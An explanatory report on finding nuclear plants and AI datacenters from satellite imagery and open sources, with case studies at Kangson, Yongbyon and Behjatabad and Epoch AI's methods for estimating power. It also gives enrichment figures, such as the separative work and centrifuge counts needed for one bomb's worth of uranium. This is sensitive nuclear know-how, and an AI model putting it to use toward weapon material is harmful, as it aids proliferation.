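# Detecting Nuclear Facilities and AI Datacenters with Satellite Imagery and Open Sources

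## What must be found, and who looks for it

Nuclear weapons depend on a few kinds of industrial plant, and governments have tried to find those plants in other countries since the Second World War. They have used spy satellites, heat measurements, air samples, trade records and informants. In 1999 the first commercial satellite able to show details smaller than a meter went into orbit, and universities, think tanks and private individuals have since joined the search. Analysts now also look for large AI datacenters, the buildings full of specialized chips where companies train and run AI models. They locate them in satellite photographs, estimate their electricity use and try to work out whose they are.

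People compare nuclear facilities and AI datacenters mainly because of proposals for international agreements on AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to catch a state that breaks such an agreement, either by training a model with more computing than the agreement allows or by building a datacenter it forbids. The paper lists satellite observation first and cites a nuclear precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, routinely uses satellite images to check what states tell it. The paper calls for methods that seldom fail and that give warning before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. Nobody has yet had to find a datacenter that a government was determined to hide. The nuclear record is the longest there is of outsiders looking for industrial plants against their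 owners' wishes.

### Two routes to weapon material

A nuclear explosion needs a fissile material, which the Office of Technology Assessment, a former research office of the US Congress, defined as an isotope (a variant of an element with a particular atomic weight) that readily splits after absorbing neutrons of any energy. Weapons programs use uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Getting enough of either is the largest technical hurdle to building a bomb, according to *Nuclear 101*, a tutorial from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Outsiders therefore most want to find the plants that make these materials.

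Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most civil reactors run on fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent, as NTI notes. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched and can in principle be used to make a bomb, though most weapons use 90 percent or more, according to the Council on Foreign Relations explainer *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?*

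The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to sort them by weight. The older method, gaseous diffusion, forces a uranium gas through porous barriers hundreds of times and needs very large buildings and a lot of electricity. The present method, the gas centrifuge, spins the gas in a fast rotor so that the heavier isotope drifts toward the wall. Each machine separates the isotopes only slightly, so the gas passes through a long chain of them.

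Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units (SWU). The work is the total value of the product and waste minus the value of the uranium fed in. The value of each batch is its mass in kilograms multiplied by V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)), where x is its share of uranium-235. Making a kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 190 SWU if the waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. The IAEA assumes that 25 kilograms of uranium-235 could make one bomb, and producing that much at 90 percent enrichment takes a little over 5,000 SWU.

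The number of centrifuges needed depends on the model. *Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* gives 5 SWU a year for the P-2, a design from Pakistan's program, 40 for a machine by the European company Urenco, and 300 for a 12-meter American one. A bomb's worth in a year therefore takes about a thousand P-2s, or fewer than twenty of the American machines. A plant with about 1,000 centrifuges would draw some 200 kilowatts and cover some 500 square meters, a little more than a basketball court. Iran's Fordow plant, which was built in secret and became public in 2009, was larger, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran Watch, a website that follows Iran's weapons programs, estimates that those machines need about 32,000 square feet (3,000 square meters) of floor space.

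The plutonium route starts in a reactor, where uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. Some states built reactors for this purpose, including the American ones at Hanford and North Korea's small one at Yongbyon. The operator then has to extract the plutonium from the used fuel, which is called reprocessing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* rates this as easier than enrichment, because plutonium and uranium are different elements and ordinary chemistry can separate them. But used fuel is so radioactive that reprocessing needs a heavily shielded building with remote-handling equipment. The plutonium route therefore requires both a reactor and a reprocessing plant, whereas a state can enrich uranium in a building the size of a warehouse.

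### What an AI datacenter is

Epoch AI, a research group that maps these sites, counts a group of buildings as one AI datacenter if they are close together (generally less than 10 kilometers apart), share a hardware owner or operator, and contain chips specialized for AI. The chips sit in racks, cabinets a little over two meters tall. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in a datacenter without AI, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Two such racks would use the entire electricity supply of the thousand-centrifuge plant.

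A datacenter's power can be given for its AI chips alone, for all its computing equipment, or for the whole facility. The other parts of the servers, such as ordinary processors and memory, multiply the chips' power draw by 1.53, and network switches and similar equipment multiply it by a further 1.14. The result is IT power, the electricity that all the computing equipment needs. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses then add a factor of about 1.4 to give total facility power. Epoch AI multiplies the three factors and gets 2.44, so a chip that draws one kilowatt adds nearly two and a half kilowatts to the site's peak demand. Large cloud companies use less power for cooling and other overhead, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a default factor of 1.2 instead of 1.4 for Google and Amazon.

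Megawatts alone do not give computing capacity, because some chips do more work per watt than others. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which performs at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. These are the five largest sites in Epoch's public data in early December 2026:

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
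| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing, because Amazon uses chips of its own design. These figures are estimates, and Epoch AI expects its IT power figure to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about four times in five. They also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a chart from early November, still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. The largest site had 237 megawatts in August 2024, and Epoch AI finds that this record has doubled every ten months since. The largest site under construction, a Microsoft project in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

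Together, the 99 sites in the data have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power, the latter nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The IT equipment at Colossus 2 alone uses more than six thousand times as much electricity as the small centrifuge plant. This gap is the main reason to expect datacenters to be easier to find than enrichment plants.

These sites train AI models and run the finished models for users, which is called inference. Training produces a model's weights, the large file of numbers that makes up the model. Wasil and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs of 2024 used roughly 10²⁵ operations. At its theoretical peak, Colossus 2 could do that many operations in about an hour. Real runs reach only part of the peak, so a few hours is more realistic. A limit on the size of a training run could therefore apply to only a small part of what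 such a site does in a year.

### The watchers

State intelligence agencies have the best sensors but publish the least. Arms control treaties use the phrase "national technical means" for a state's own satellites, sensors and intercepts, which it can use without the consent of the state it is observing. Wasil and colleagues extend the phrase to informants, customs records and financial data. Some of this work is multinational. SatCen's *Annual Report 2025* describes the European Union's satellite intelligence center, which has existed since 1992.

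The IAEA starts from each state's declaration of its nuclear material and facilities, which inspectors check against what they find on site. According to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*, the state supplies the great majority of the information the agency uses, and other states and organizations supply a very small part. A site is undeclared if its owner was required to report it and did not. The IAEA (2016) lists four routine uses of satellite images: checking states' reports, planning inspections, watching known sites for changes and identifying possible undeclared activities.

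Satellite images matter most where inspectors cannot go, because they let the IAEA question a government about activity at sites it cannot enter. In February 2026 Iran wrote to the IAEA that the normal inspection regime was "legally untenable and materially impracticable" after the attacks on the country. Four days later the IAEA (2026) informed Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance of a tunnel complex at Isfahan, a site tied to uranium enriched up to 60 percent.

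Independent analysts use the same commercial images but have no right to enter the sites they study. Open Nuclear Network, for example, used such images to report new tunneling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Many of these groups publish their images and reasoning so others can check them.

No inspectorate exists for datacenters, and states don't have to declare them, so intelligence agencies and groups like Epoch AI do the mapping. Epoch estimates that on December 3, 2026 its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. That figure is weak evidence for or against the existence of secret sites. The missing capacity includes many small or older datacenters that Epoch leaves out on purpose or has not reached. Epoch found the sites in its database largely through company announcements, news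 reports and social media, and most of them are in the United States, where local governments often put building and air-quality permits online. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had 15 percent.

### What satellites record

Most of this work relies on electro-optical images, which record reflected sunlight as a camera does. *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* (Krawec, 2025) sorts them by the bands of light they capture. A panchromatic image has a single band and looks black and white. A multispectral image has several bands, sometimes including light the eye can't see, and a hyperspectral image has tens to hundreds of narrow bands, which can help tell materials apart. Most color pictures on Google Earth are pan-sharpened, meaning that software has combined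 a sharp panchromatic image with a blurrier color one.

Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites pass over the same place every five days, and their 10-meter images are free. In those images, a reactor building 50 meters long is five pixels long, and a car is too small to make out. Krawec chose half-meter images for a reactor study, in which a car is about nine pixels long. Epoch AI wants 30 centimeters or better to count the fans on cooling units, which it uses to estimate a site's power. The viewing angle also matters, because an image taken from straight overhead shows roofs but not walls.

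Sharp images cover less ground than coarse ones, as Trajectory Magazine's *Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications* describes for nuclear work, and they cost money. Analysts therefore search free, coarse images for changes such as newly cleared land, then buy sharp images of those spots. Krawec calls this tipping and cueing. It works well for construction in the open but poorly for equipment installed inside an old factory.

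Synthetic aperture radar satellites send out their own signal, so they work at night and through cloud, and comparing two passes over the same place can reveal very small movements of the ground. Open Nuclear Network's *Usage of Synthetic Aperture Radar Data for Nuclear Fuel Cycle Monitoring* applies this method to a mountain near Natanz, Iran's main enrichment complex, using roughly 200 radar images from each of two directions between 2014 and 2022. The ground above the tunnel entrances began to shift faster in late 2020 and early 2021, when the digging started. Other analysts had already spotted the excavation, so the result confirms a known site but does not prove that radar alone would have found it.

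Thermal infrared sensors record the heat that surfaces give off. Few commercial satellites can do this in fine detail, and the supply of such images is fragile. HotSat-1, a British satellite built to take them, failed six months after its launch in 2023.

### Where it is, what it is for, whether it is running

A photograph, a customs record or an informant's tip may settle one of these three questions and leave the others open. The first question is location, and satellites are often worse at finding a site than their pictures suggest. One-meter images of Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta show the production areas well enough to estimate the plant's scale, but analysts already knew where the plant was. *Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* concludes that other information must first supply the rough location of a small secret plant. Epoch's searches often begin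 the same way. Its staff read that Amazon had datacenters in Madison County, Mississippi, found freshly cleared land in satellite images of the county, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they knew in Indiana.

Analysts infer a site's purpose from its buildings. Krawec examines a site on the Chinese coast with two CFR-600 reactors, which are cooled with liquid sodium and produce more plutonium than they consume. A domed roof marks the reactor building, and four thin stacks could be towers for argon, the gas that keeps sodium away from air and water. Krawec writes "likely" and "could be" throughout, and even a certain identification would not show whether the plutonium is for fuel or for weapons. Enrichment plants are even harder to identify because they look much like other industrial buildings from above. Cooling equipment usually identifies a datacenter, but the contracts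 that determine which AI company uses the chips are often secret.

Whether a site is running can be the hardest of the three to judge from a picture. Many reactors send up steam, but a sodium-cooled one may show no plume at full power, so the absence of a plume over the CFR-600 doesn't show that it is shut down. Krawec relied mainly on water flowing from the plant back into the sea to conclude that at least one unit was probably operating. A finished datacenter may hold few chips, and Epoch's megawatt figures measure capacity, of which sites typically use 60 to 80 percent on average. Epoch sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to establish when a building has started up. Turning fans show that chips are running, but not whether they are training a new model or serving an old one.

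## Recognizing enrichment plants and reactors in satellite photographs

An analyst can seldom tell from the roof of an industrial building what happens inside. Krawec wrote the CFR-600 study mentioned above as a guide for beginners, published by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank. It divides the work into establishing the context, collecting images, analyzing them, and drawing conclusions, though these steps can overlap or change order.

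### A reactor on the Chinese coast

Context covers what an analyst can learn without the satellite image. For the CFR-600, Krawec's questions include the climate and terrain, the reactor's specifications, the organizations that built it, when fuel arrived, and what other analysts have already identified. Older sodium-cooled reactors elsewhere suggest what the buildings should look like. So Krawec expected a concrete building 40 to 50 meters long near the middle of the site, probably domed, with no windows, few entrances and a ventilation stack beside it.

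An image's date can matter as much as its sharpness. Krawec wanted one image from 2025, to see the current state of the site, and one from late 2022, when the second reactor building still had no roof. An image from September 30, 2022 shows the outline of the reactor vessel. Once the roof is closed, photographs from above can't show the vessel, so an analyst who comes to a site later needs archived images.

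The next step is to match expected parts to visible ones. A dome is hard to see from straight overhead, so Krawec recognized this one by the curved edge of its shadow. A ground photograph taken during construction confirmed the footprint. A large rectangular building joined to the reactor by a corridor is probably the turbine hall, but Krawec couldn't tell whether it also holds the steam generators, because vents vary too much in shape. Missing features are also evidence, since a sodium-cooled reactor should not have the open cooling ponds that a water-cooled one may have.

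Krawec concluded only that the site's features are consistent with a sodium-cooled breeder reactor. The case was easy because the reactor's type and location were already public. The study shows how to follow the progress of a known site, but it can't show how often the same method would mistake another plant for a reactor, since Krawec never had to choose between candidates.

### Signs of each kind of plant

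Some nuclear buildings have shapes that few other industries need, and others could be almost anything.

| Site | What an analyst can see | What else it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor | Domed or cylindrical containment building, stack, turbine hall, cooling towers or water channels | Coal and gas plants share everything except the containment building |
| Gaseous diffusion plant | Enormous process buildings, very large power supply | Few other industries |
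| Centrifuge plant | Wide hall with few windows, air conditioning, fences | Warehouses, electronics and machinery factories |
| Reprocessing plant | Long, narrow, thick-walled building, tall stack, waste tanks | Some chemical plants |
| Tunnelled site | Entrances, heaps of excavated rock, new roads, explosives store | Mines, missile bases, ammunition depots |

Reprocessing plants get their shape from the shielding they need. The designers of the American plants at Hanford put the chemical steps in a row of thick-walled concrete cells. The T Plant there is more than 250 meters long and only about 20 meters wide, a shape few factories share. A nearby reactor is further evidence, because reprocessing plants use spent reactor fuel.

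Owners can also disguise a reactor. Syria put the one at Al Kibar inside a plain, box-shaped building, so a building without a dome may still contain a reactor.

Centrifuge halls are hard to recognize because many civilian factories also need steady temperatures, clean air and reliable electricity. Analysts therefore rely on clues in the surroundings, such as a security perimeter that seems excessive for the apparent business, cylinders of the kind used for uranium gas, or a known nuclear complex next door. Haddal, Ohlinger and colleagues stress in *Detection via Persistence* that analysts must know the nuclear industry well enough to tell its equipment from that of other industries, or they can mistake harmless activity for a weapons program. Haddal and Ohlinger worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, and the satellite company BlackSky.

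### Kangson

The longest public argument over such a hall concerned a site near Pyongyang. In May 2018 the Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank led by the physicist David Albright, published a report on a suspected secret enrichment plant called Kangson, without giving its location. In July the journalist Ankit Panda, who had worked with Jeffrey Lewis and other analysts at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, reported in *The Diplomat* that the plant was in a walled compound southwest of the capital. People familiar with US intelligence had described the site as an enrichment plant.

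The images fitted that description, showing a large hall dating from the early 2000s, a perimeter wall and nearby housing. Snow tended to melt on the hall's roof in winter, but it does so on any big heated factory. The claim that the hall held centrifuges came from intelligence that outsiders could not examine, and some European officials were not convinced.

In December 2020, Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, argued on 38 North, a website about North Korea, that the layout and visible infrastructure at Kangson fitted a workshop for centrifuge parts better than a working enrichment plant. In its reports from that period, the IAEA discussed what would follow "if" Kangson was an enrichment plant. Both sides had much the same pictures but disagreed about how much equipment must be visible outside an enrichment plant, and few known plants were available for comparison.

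Ground photographs added evidence that Kangson is an enrichment plant. In September 2024 North Korean state media published pictures of Kim Jong Un walking between long rows of centrifuges, without naming the site. Analysts compared the columns, ceiling and proportions of the rooms with satellite images of candidate buildings. They found a match at Kangson, including the annex built onto the main hall earlier that year. In November 2024 the IAEA also found the photographs consistent with the main building and its new annex.

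So the 2018 identification of the site was very probably right, but the pictures don't show when the centrifuges were installed. Heinonen may also have been wrong about 2020, but a hall full of machines in 2024 doesn't prove it.

### Yongbyon's enrichment buildings

The public also learned of North Korea's best-known enrichment hall from insiders. In November 2010 officials at the Yongbyon nuclear complex showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall that they said held 2,000 centrifuges, in a part of the complex that had once made reactor fuel. Satellites had photographed Yongbyon for years, but no analyst had publicly identified the building as an enrichment plant.

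The officials told Hecker the plant had a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year. At 190 SWU per kilogram, that is enough for about 42 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium a year, or roughly one and a half bombs by the IAEA's measure. Once analysts knew which building held the plant, they could track changes in its size. By 2013 North Korea had roughly doubled the hall's floor area. If the new half held the same type of machines at the same spacing, capacity would have doubled too. Outsiders could not check this, so floor area is better evidence of what a hall could hold than of what it produces.

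A known plant also helps analysts recognize others. In June 2025 the IAEA reported that a new building at Yongbyon had dimensions and features similar to Kangson's. The agency could make that comparison with more confidence than in 2018 because the 2024 photographs had largely established what Kangson was.

Analysts outside government noticed the most recent change first. In September 2026, NK Pro, a subscription service of the news site NK News, reported that North Korea was upgrading an older enrichment facility at Yongbyon. *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* (Zwirko, 2026) reports that on November 18 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's board that North Korea had expanded the plant. The agreement is reassuring, but the two accounts are not fully independent. The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009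 and depends heavily on satellite images there, so its statement is much like a second reading of the same kind of evidence.

### Behjatabad

Analysts have dated the main stages of construction of an underground complex at Behjatabad in central Iran, but they don't know what it is for. A Twitter user seems to have spotted it first, according to *A New UGF Near Isfahan* (Lair, 2026), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (a UGF is an underground facility). The Institute for Science and International Security published its own chronology a week later.

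*İran'ın İsfahan ve Natanz nükleer sahaları arasında hızla yer altı tesisi*, a report by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, gives the most detailed account of that chronology. Builders began clearing land between December 7 and 12, 2025, and had started a road toward the future tunnels by January 11. Activity appeared at the eastern tunnel area on April 3, a heap of excavated rock on April 28, and a western tunnel area on June 12. The dates come from free Sentinel-2 images, and the five-day range for the start matches the time between the satellites' passes. Lair puts the start in January, a minor difference of a few weeks.

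Ten-meter images can show roads and rock heaps, but seeing finer details required a sharper image. One taken by the company Vantor on November 24 shows several checkpoints, a perimeter wall, at least four active tunnel entrances and what looks like a storage area for explosives, according to *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Satellite images show fast construction of underground Iran facility* reports the institute's estimate that the finished security perimeter should enclose about 12,000 acres (49 square kilometers).

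Lair concluded from the images that the builders first dug into the western side of the mountain and gave up after a few months. The rock from those abandoned holes is red or burgundy, while the rock from the entrances still in use is gray and gold, which suggests that the first spot had poor geology for tunneling. Based on elevation data from Google Earth, the tunnels would be about 150 meters below the surface if they run straight in, and 200 meters or more if they turn toward the center of the mountain, but no image shows which way they go. The Fordow enrichment plant is estimated to be 80 to 100 meters deep.

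Lair guesses that the site is a missile base because its location and tunnel entrances resemble those of other Iranian missile bases. Such bases usually have surface garages and buildings for checking missiles, and Lair will reconsider if Iran finishes the site without them. Stating this condition is useful because anyone can check the guess against later images.

The institute also thinks a military function such as missiles is likely, but adds that a nuclear purpose "cannot be ruled out", which is true of almost any deep tunnel in Iran. The site lies 62 kilometers from both the Isfahan nuclear complex and Pickaxe Mountain, another tunnelled site near Natanz. The equal distances are very weak evidence of what the tunnels are for.

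In *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, Bermudez (2026) found more construction at Pickaxe Mountain in 2026 than at any earlier time in the site's history. Iran denies that any nuclear activity is under way there and has kept the IAEA out. But Cook reports that, according to the agency, Iran has announced plans for nuclear-related work there since 2020. Iran's own statements are therefore the main reason to treat Pickaxe as a nuclear site, and there are no comparable statements about Behjatabad.

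Nearly a year passed between the first clearing at Behjatabad and the public reports. The early images were free throughout, but finding the site required someone to look at that particular mountain.

### Automated recognition

Software could search every mountain for nuclear sites, and researchers have tried to train it to recognize them. At the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, Elliott, Shields and colleagues (2022), in *Satellite Imagery Analysis for Critical Infrastructure*, trained a neural network to sort satellite images into four classes: nuclear reactors, natural gas power plants, hydroelectric dams and electrical substations. They started with a list of 338 reactors and ended up with 242 usable sites. The network identified 98 percent of reactors correctly and mistook about 2 percent for substations and 1 percent for dams (the figures are rounded).

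The result is good, but the test was far easier than a real search. Every image belonged to one of four classes, so the network was never tested on other sites, such as cement works or airports. All the reactors were known power plants that nobody had tried to hide. The test included no enrichment halls, which would be much harder to learn because only a few dozen exist and they look like ordinary factories. The researchers called for rigorous further testing.

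A low error rate can also mislead when the target is rare. Suppose a program searched 100,000 industrial sites in a country with one hidden reactor and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the ordinary sites. It would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Even if it also flagged the reactor, each alarm would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The program could still save analysts a lot of work by narrowing 100,000 sites to about 1,000, but they would need other evidence to confirm any alarm.

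Software can also look for changes at a site instead of classifying it, but deciding which changes matter can be difficult. Elliott and colleagues subtracted one image of the McGuire nuclear power station in North Carolina from another taken eleven days later. The differences they marked included clouds and parked cars as well as a settling basin. In May 2018, Haddal and colleagues spent two weeks collecting images of an industrial plant under construction as a stand-in for a nuclear site. The set of fewer than 50 images contained thousands of changes, and the team analyzed only a fraction of them.

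Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe systems that combine AI with thermal images as promising, but say that fully automatic detection remains difficult because states deliberately obscure the signs. AI has improved a great deal since the Idaho test, and a current model would probably do better on the same images. However, there are still too few confirmed hidden plants to test models on, so their error rates on these sites, which matter most, could only be guessed.

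### Dependence on image companies

Apart from the free European images, most of the images described here came from private companies, and an analyst who orders one may not get it. Haddal and colleagues asked seven providers for 33 images of their test site and received 26, after waiting nearly two days on average for each. Those delays were ordinary, but in 2026 analysts lost access to most new commercial images of Iran for months.

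The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. *Blind Spots* (CJR, 2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes how Planet Labs, an American company that photographs most of the world's land every day, then restricted its images in three steps. On March 6 the company announced a four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. On March 11 it extended the delay to fourteen days and added all of Iran. On April 4 it told customers that the US government had asked all providers to withhold images of the region indefinitely, and it made its halt retroactive to March 9. It promised exceptions for urgent needs or the public interest, according to *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026).

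Vantor, formerly Maxar, told Shakil that the government had not contacted it. The company was applying its own limits on who could order or buy images of areas where US forces were operating. Such limits may differ little in practice from ones the government requests, because the US government is these companies' largest customer, as noted by the open-source analyst Ollie Ballinger, cited in Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026).

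Washington can also order American satellite operators to withhold images for national security under the licenses they need to operate. It has never formally invoked this power, called shutter control. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon instead bought all the available capacity of the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. CJR calls the scope and length of the 2026 restrictions unprecedented. There were no comparable restrictions during the shorter war of June 2025, and Maxar published images of the damage at Fordow soon after the American strikes.

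Planet kept taking photographs during the halt, so the record was preserved, though analysts had to wait for it. In early July the company restored access to images of almost 800 places in Iran, according to InternetUA's *Супутник показав ступінь пошкодження військових і ядерних об’єктів Ірану* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a BBC report. SatNews (2026), a trade publication, reported that the blackout had lasted nearly four months and that researchers could now reconstruct what had happened around Isfahan. By late November Militarnyi still described access to the company's Middle East images as only partly restored.

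A delay of four months is a nuisance when monitoring tunnels that take a year to dig, but it could mean that outsiders learn of vehicles moving nuclear material out of a damaged site long after the material has gone. The Behjatabad chronology could still be compiled because its dates of April 3, April 28 and June 12, all within the blackout, came from the European satellites.

The official reason for the restrictions was that Iran might use the images to choose targets. Lair told CJR that a two-week delay would have solved that problem, and doubted that an indefinite hold was necessary. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from American companies, and Iran had other sources. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that Chinese and other competitors soon offered images of the same places. Independent analysts also had alternatives,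 including the European company Airbus, which charges a few hundred dollars per image. But they could not easily replace Planet's near-daily coverage, which lets someone look back at a site that nobody had thought to watch.

Analysts may face more such limits. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government.

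## Recognizing AI datacenters in satellite photographs and estimating their power

From above, a large AI datacenter looks much like a distribution warehouse, a long building with a flat, pale roof. The main difference is the large amount of cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building. The chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so analysts can estimate the site's power by counting the equipment. The method doesn't work for a small centrifuge hall, where ordinary commercial air conditioning can handle the heat.

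### Cooling, generators and a substation

Epoch AI looks for three features that together mark a modern AI datacenter: external cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

Cooling equipment is the most distinctive feature of an AI datacenter in satellite images. A cooling tower cools water by evaporating some of it, and it appears from above as a large block with a few wide, round fan openings. An air-cooled chiller blows air over a coil filled with refrigerant, and it looks like a shipping container with many small fans on top. At Stargate Abilene, the Texas site that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, each chiller has 24 fans. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a resolution of 50 centimeters is enough to identify most features of a datacenter, but not the small chiller fans. Water-cooled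 chillers usually stand indoors, out of satellites' view, but they still need cooling towers outside.

A building as big as a data hall but with only trucks and loading areas along its edges is probably a warehouse.

Backup generators are usually diesel engines in long, narrow housings, lined up at regular intervals along the building. Unlike chillers, they have no fans on top, and some have visible exhaust stacks. Many factories and hospitals keep a few generators, but a datacenter may have dozens to keep the chips running if the grid fails.

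The substation lowers the voltage of the grid supply. In the United States it is typically an open gray lot with transformers and metal frames. In China and the Gulf states it is often inside a building, although in China cables usually come out of the building. A substation by itself is weak evidence of a datacenter, because other industries need as much electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, notes that aluminum smelters and desalination plants have comparable power lines, and suggests sending inspectors to every smelter in case an owner has secretly turned one into a datacenter.

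Cooling equipment is therefore the main evidence that a building is a datacenter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that analysts may struggle to tell datacenters from other industrial buildings and, like *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), identifies cooling as the likely difference. A smelter converted into a datacenter would still have to get rid of heat, and cooling units of a new type would appear on or around the old building.

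Analysts have had more success confirming datacenters than finding them without a lead. Epoch AI came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, but it was already searching there for part of Meta's Prometheus datacenter. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even very large datacenters from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. A substation next door may also serve a factory instead. The Federation considers automated searches mostly conceptual for now, since software would need many training images and would have the same trouble telling datacenters from other industrial sites.

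### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI starts with power because it can use that figure to estimate computing capacity and cost, its senior researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI's cooling model has three steps.

The researchers first estimate how much heat each cooling unit can remove. They collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products and fitted a statistical relationship between capacity and things that are visible from above: the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. Chillers and cooling towers have separate relationships. The remaining steps are multiplication and division:

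IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is needed because the cooling must remove heat from power supplies and lights as well as from the chips and their servers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. Peak PUE, the factor of 1.2 or 1.4 mentioned earlier, uses capacities instead of averages. A site's cooling capacity should fall between its IT power and its total facility power.

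Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the first step. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From those numbers, the model estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit document gives the same equipment's water capacity as 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry counts every three gallons a minute as one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies 48,160 tons, or about 211.7 megawatts. The two figures differ by roughly half a percent.

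This match is impressive, but it tests only the estimate of heat from the fans. Google's peak PUE is about 1.2, so the formulas would put the building's IT power between 175 and 210 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 megawatts for each of the site's three buildings. An outsider with only the photograph would therefore have overestimated this building's IT power by a factor of two or more. Google may have installed spare towers, or sized them for hotter chips than it uses now.

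### From megawatts to chips

To turn IT power into a number of chips, Epoch AI divides it by the power of one chip and by the server and network overheads given earlier, which multiply to about 1.74:

Number of chips = IT power / (chip power × 1.74)

Suppose a site has 100 megawatts of IT power and uses B200 chips in Nvidia's standard 72-chip racks. Each chip draws about 1.2 kilowatts, or 2.09 kilowatts with its share of the overheads. Dividing 100,000 kilowatts by 2.09 gives about 48,000 chips. A B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the site has about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

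*How to Catch a GPU* uses a shortcut of 10,000 H100-equivalents for every 10 megawatts, which gives 100,000 for the same site. If the 100 megawatts were total facility power and the PUE were 1.4, only 71 megawatts would be left for the computers, and the earlier estimate would fall to about 86,000. Press reports often don't make clear whether a power figure covers the whole facility or only the computers.

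The H100-equivalent also depends on how performance is measured. Nvidia advertises 3.958 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second for the H100, but that figure assumes the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. Epoch AI halves it because, as far as its researchers know, most large training runs don't use this trick. They treat other chips the same way and divide each site's total by the halved H100 figure.

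The type of chip matters a great deal. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that a site in northern China has 169 megawatts of IT power but only 32,000 H100-equivalents, because it uses Nvidia's H20, a chip the company weakened to comply with US export rules. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a site in Inner Mongolia gets 81,000 from almost exactly the same power. The last column of this table divides each site's computing capacity by its IT power:

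| Site | Main chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia B200 generation | 824 | 1,019,000 | 124,000 |
| Google Omaha | Google's own (TPUs) | 237 | 199,000 | 84,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon's own (Trainium) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 79,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 48,000 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 19,000 |

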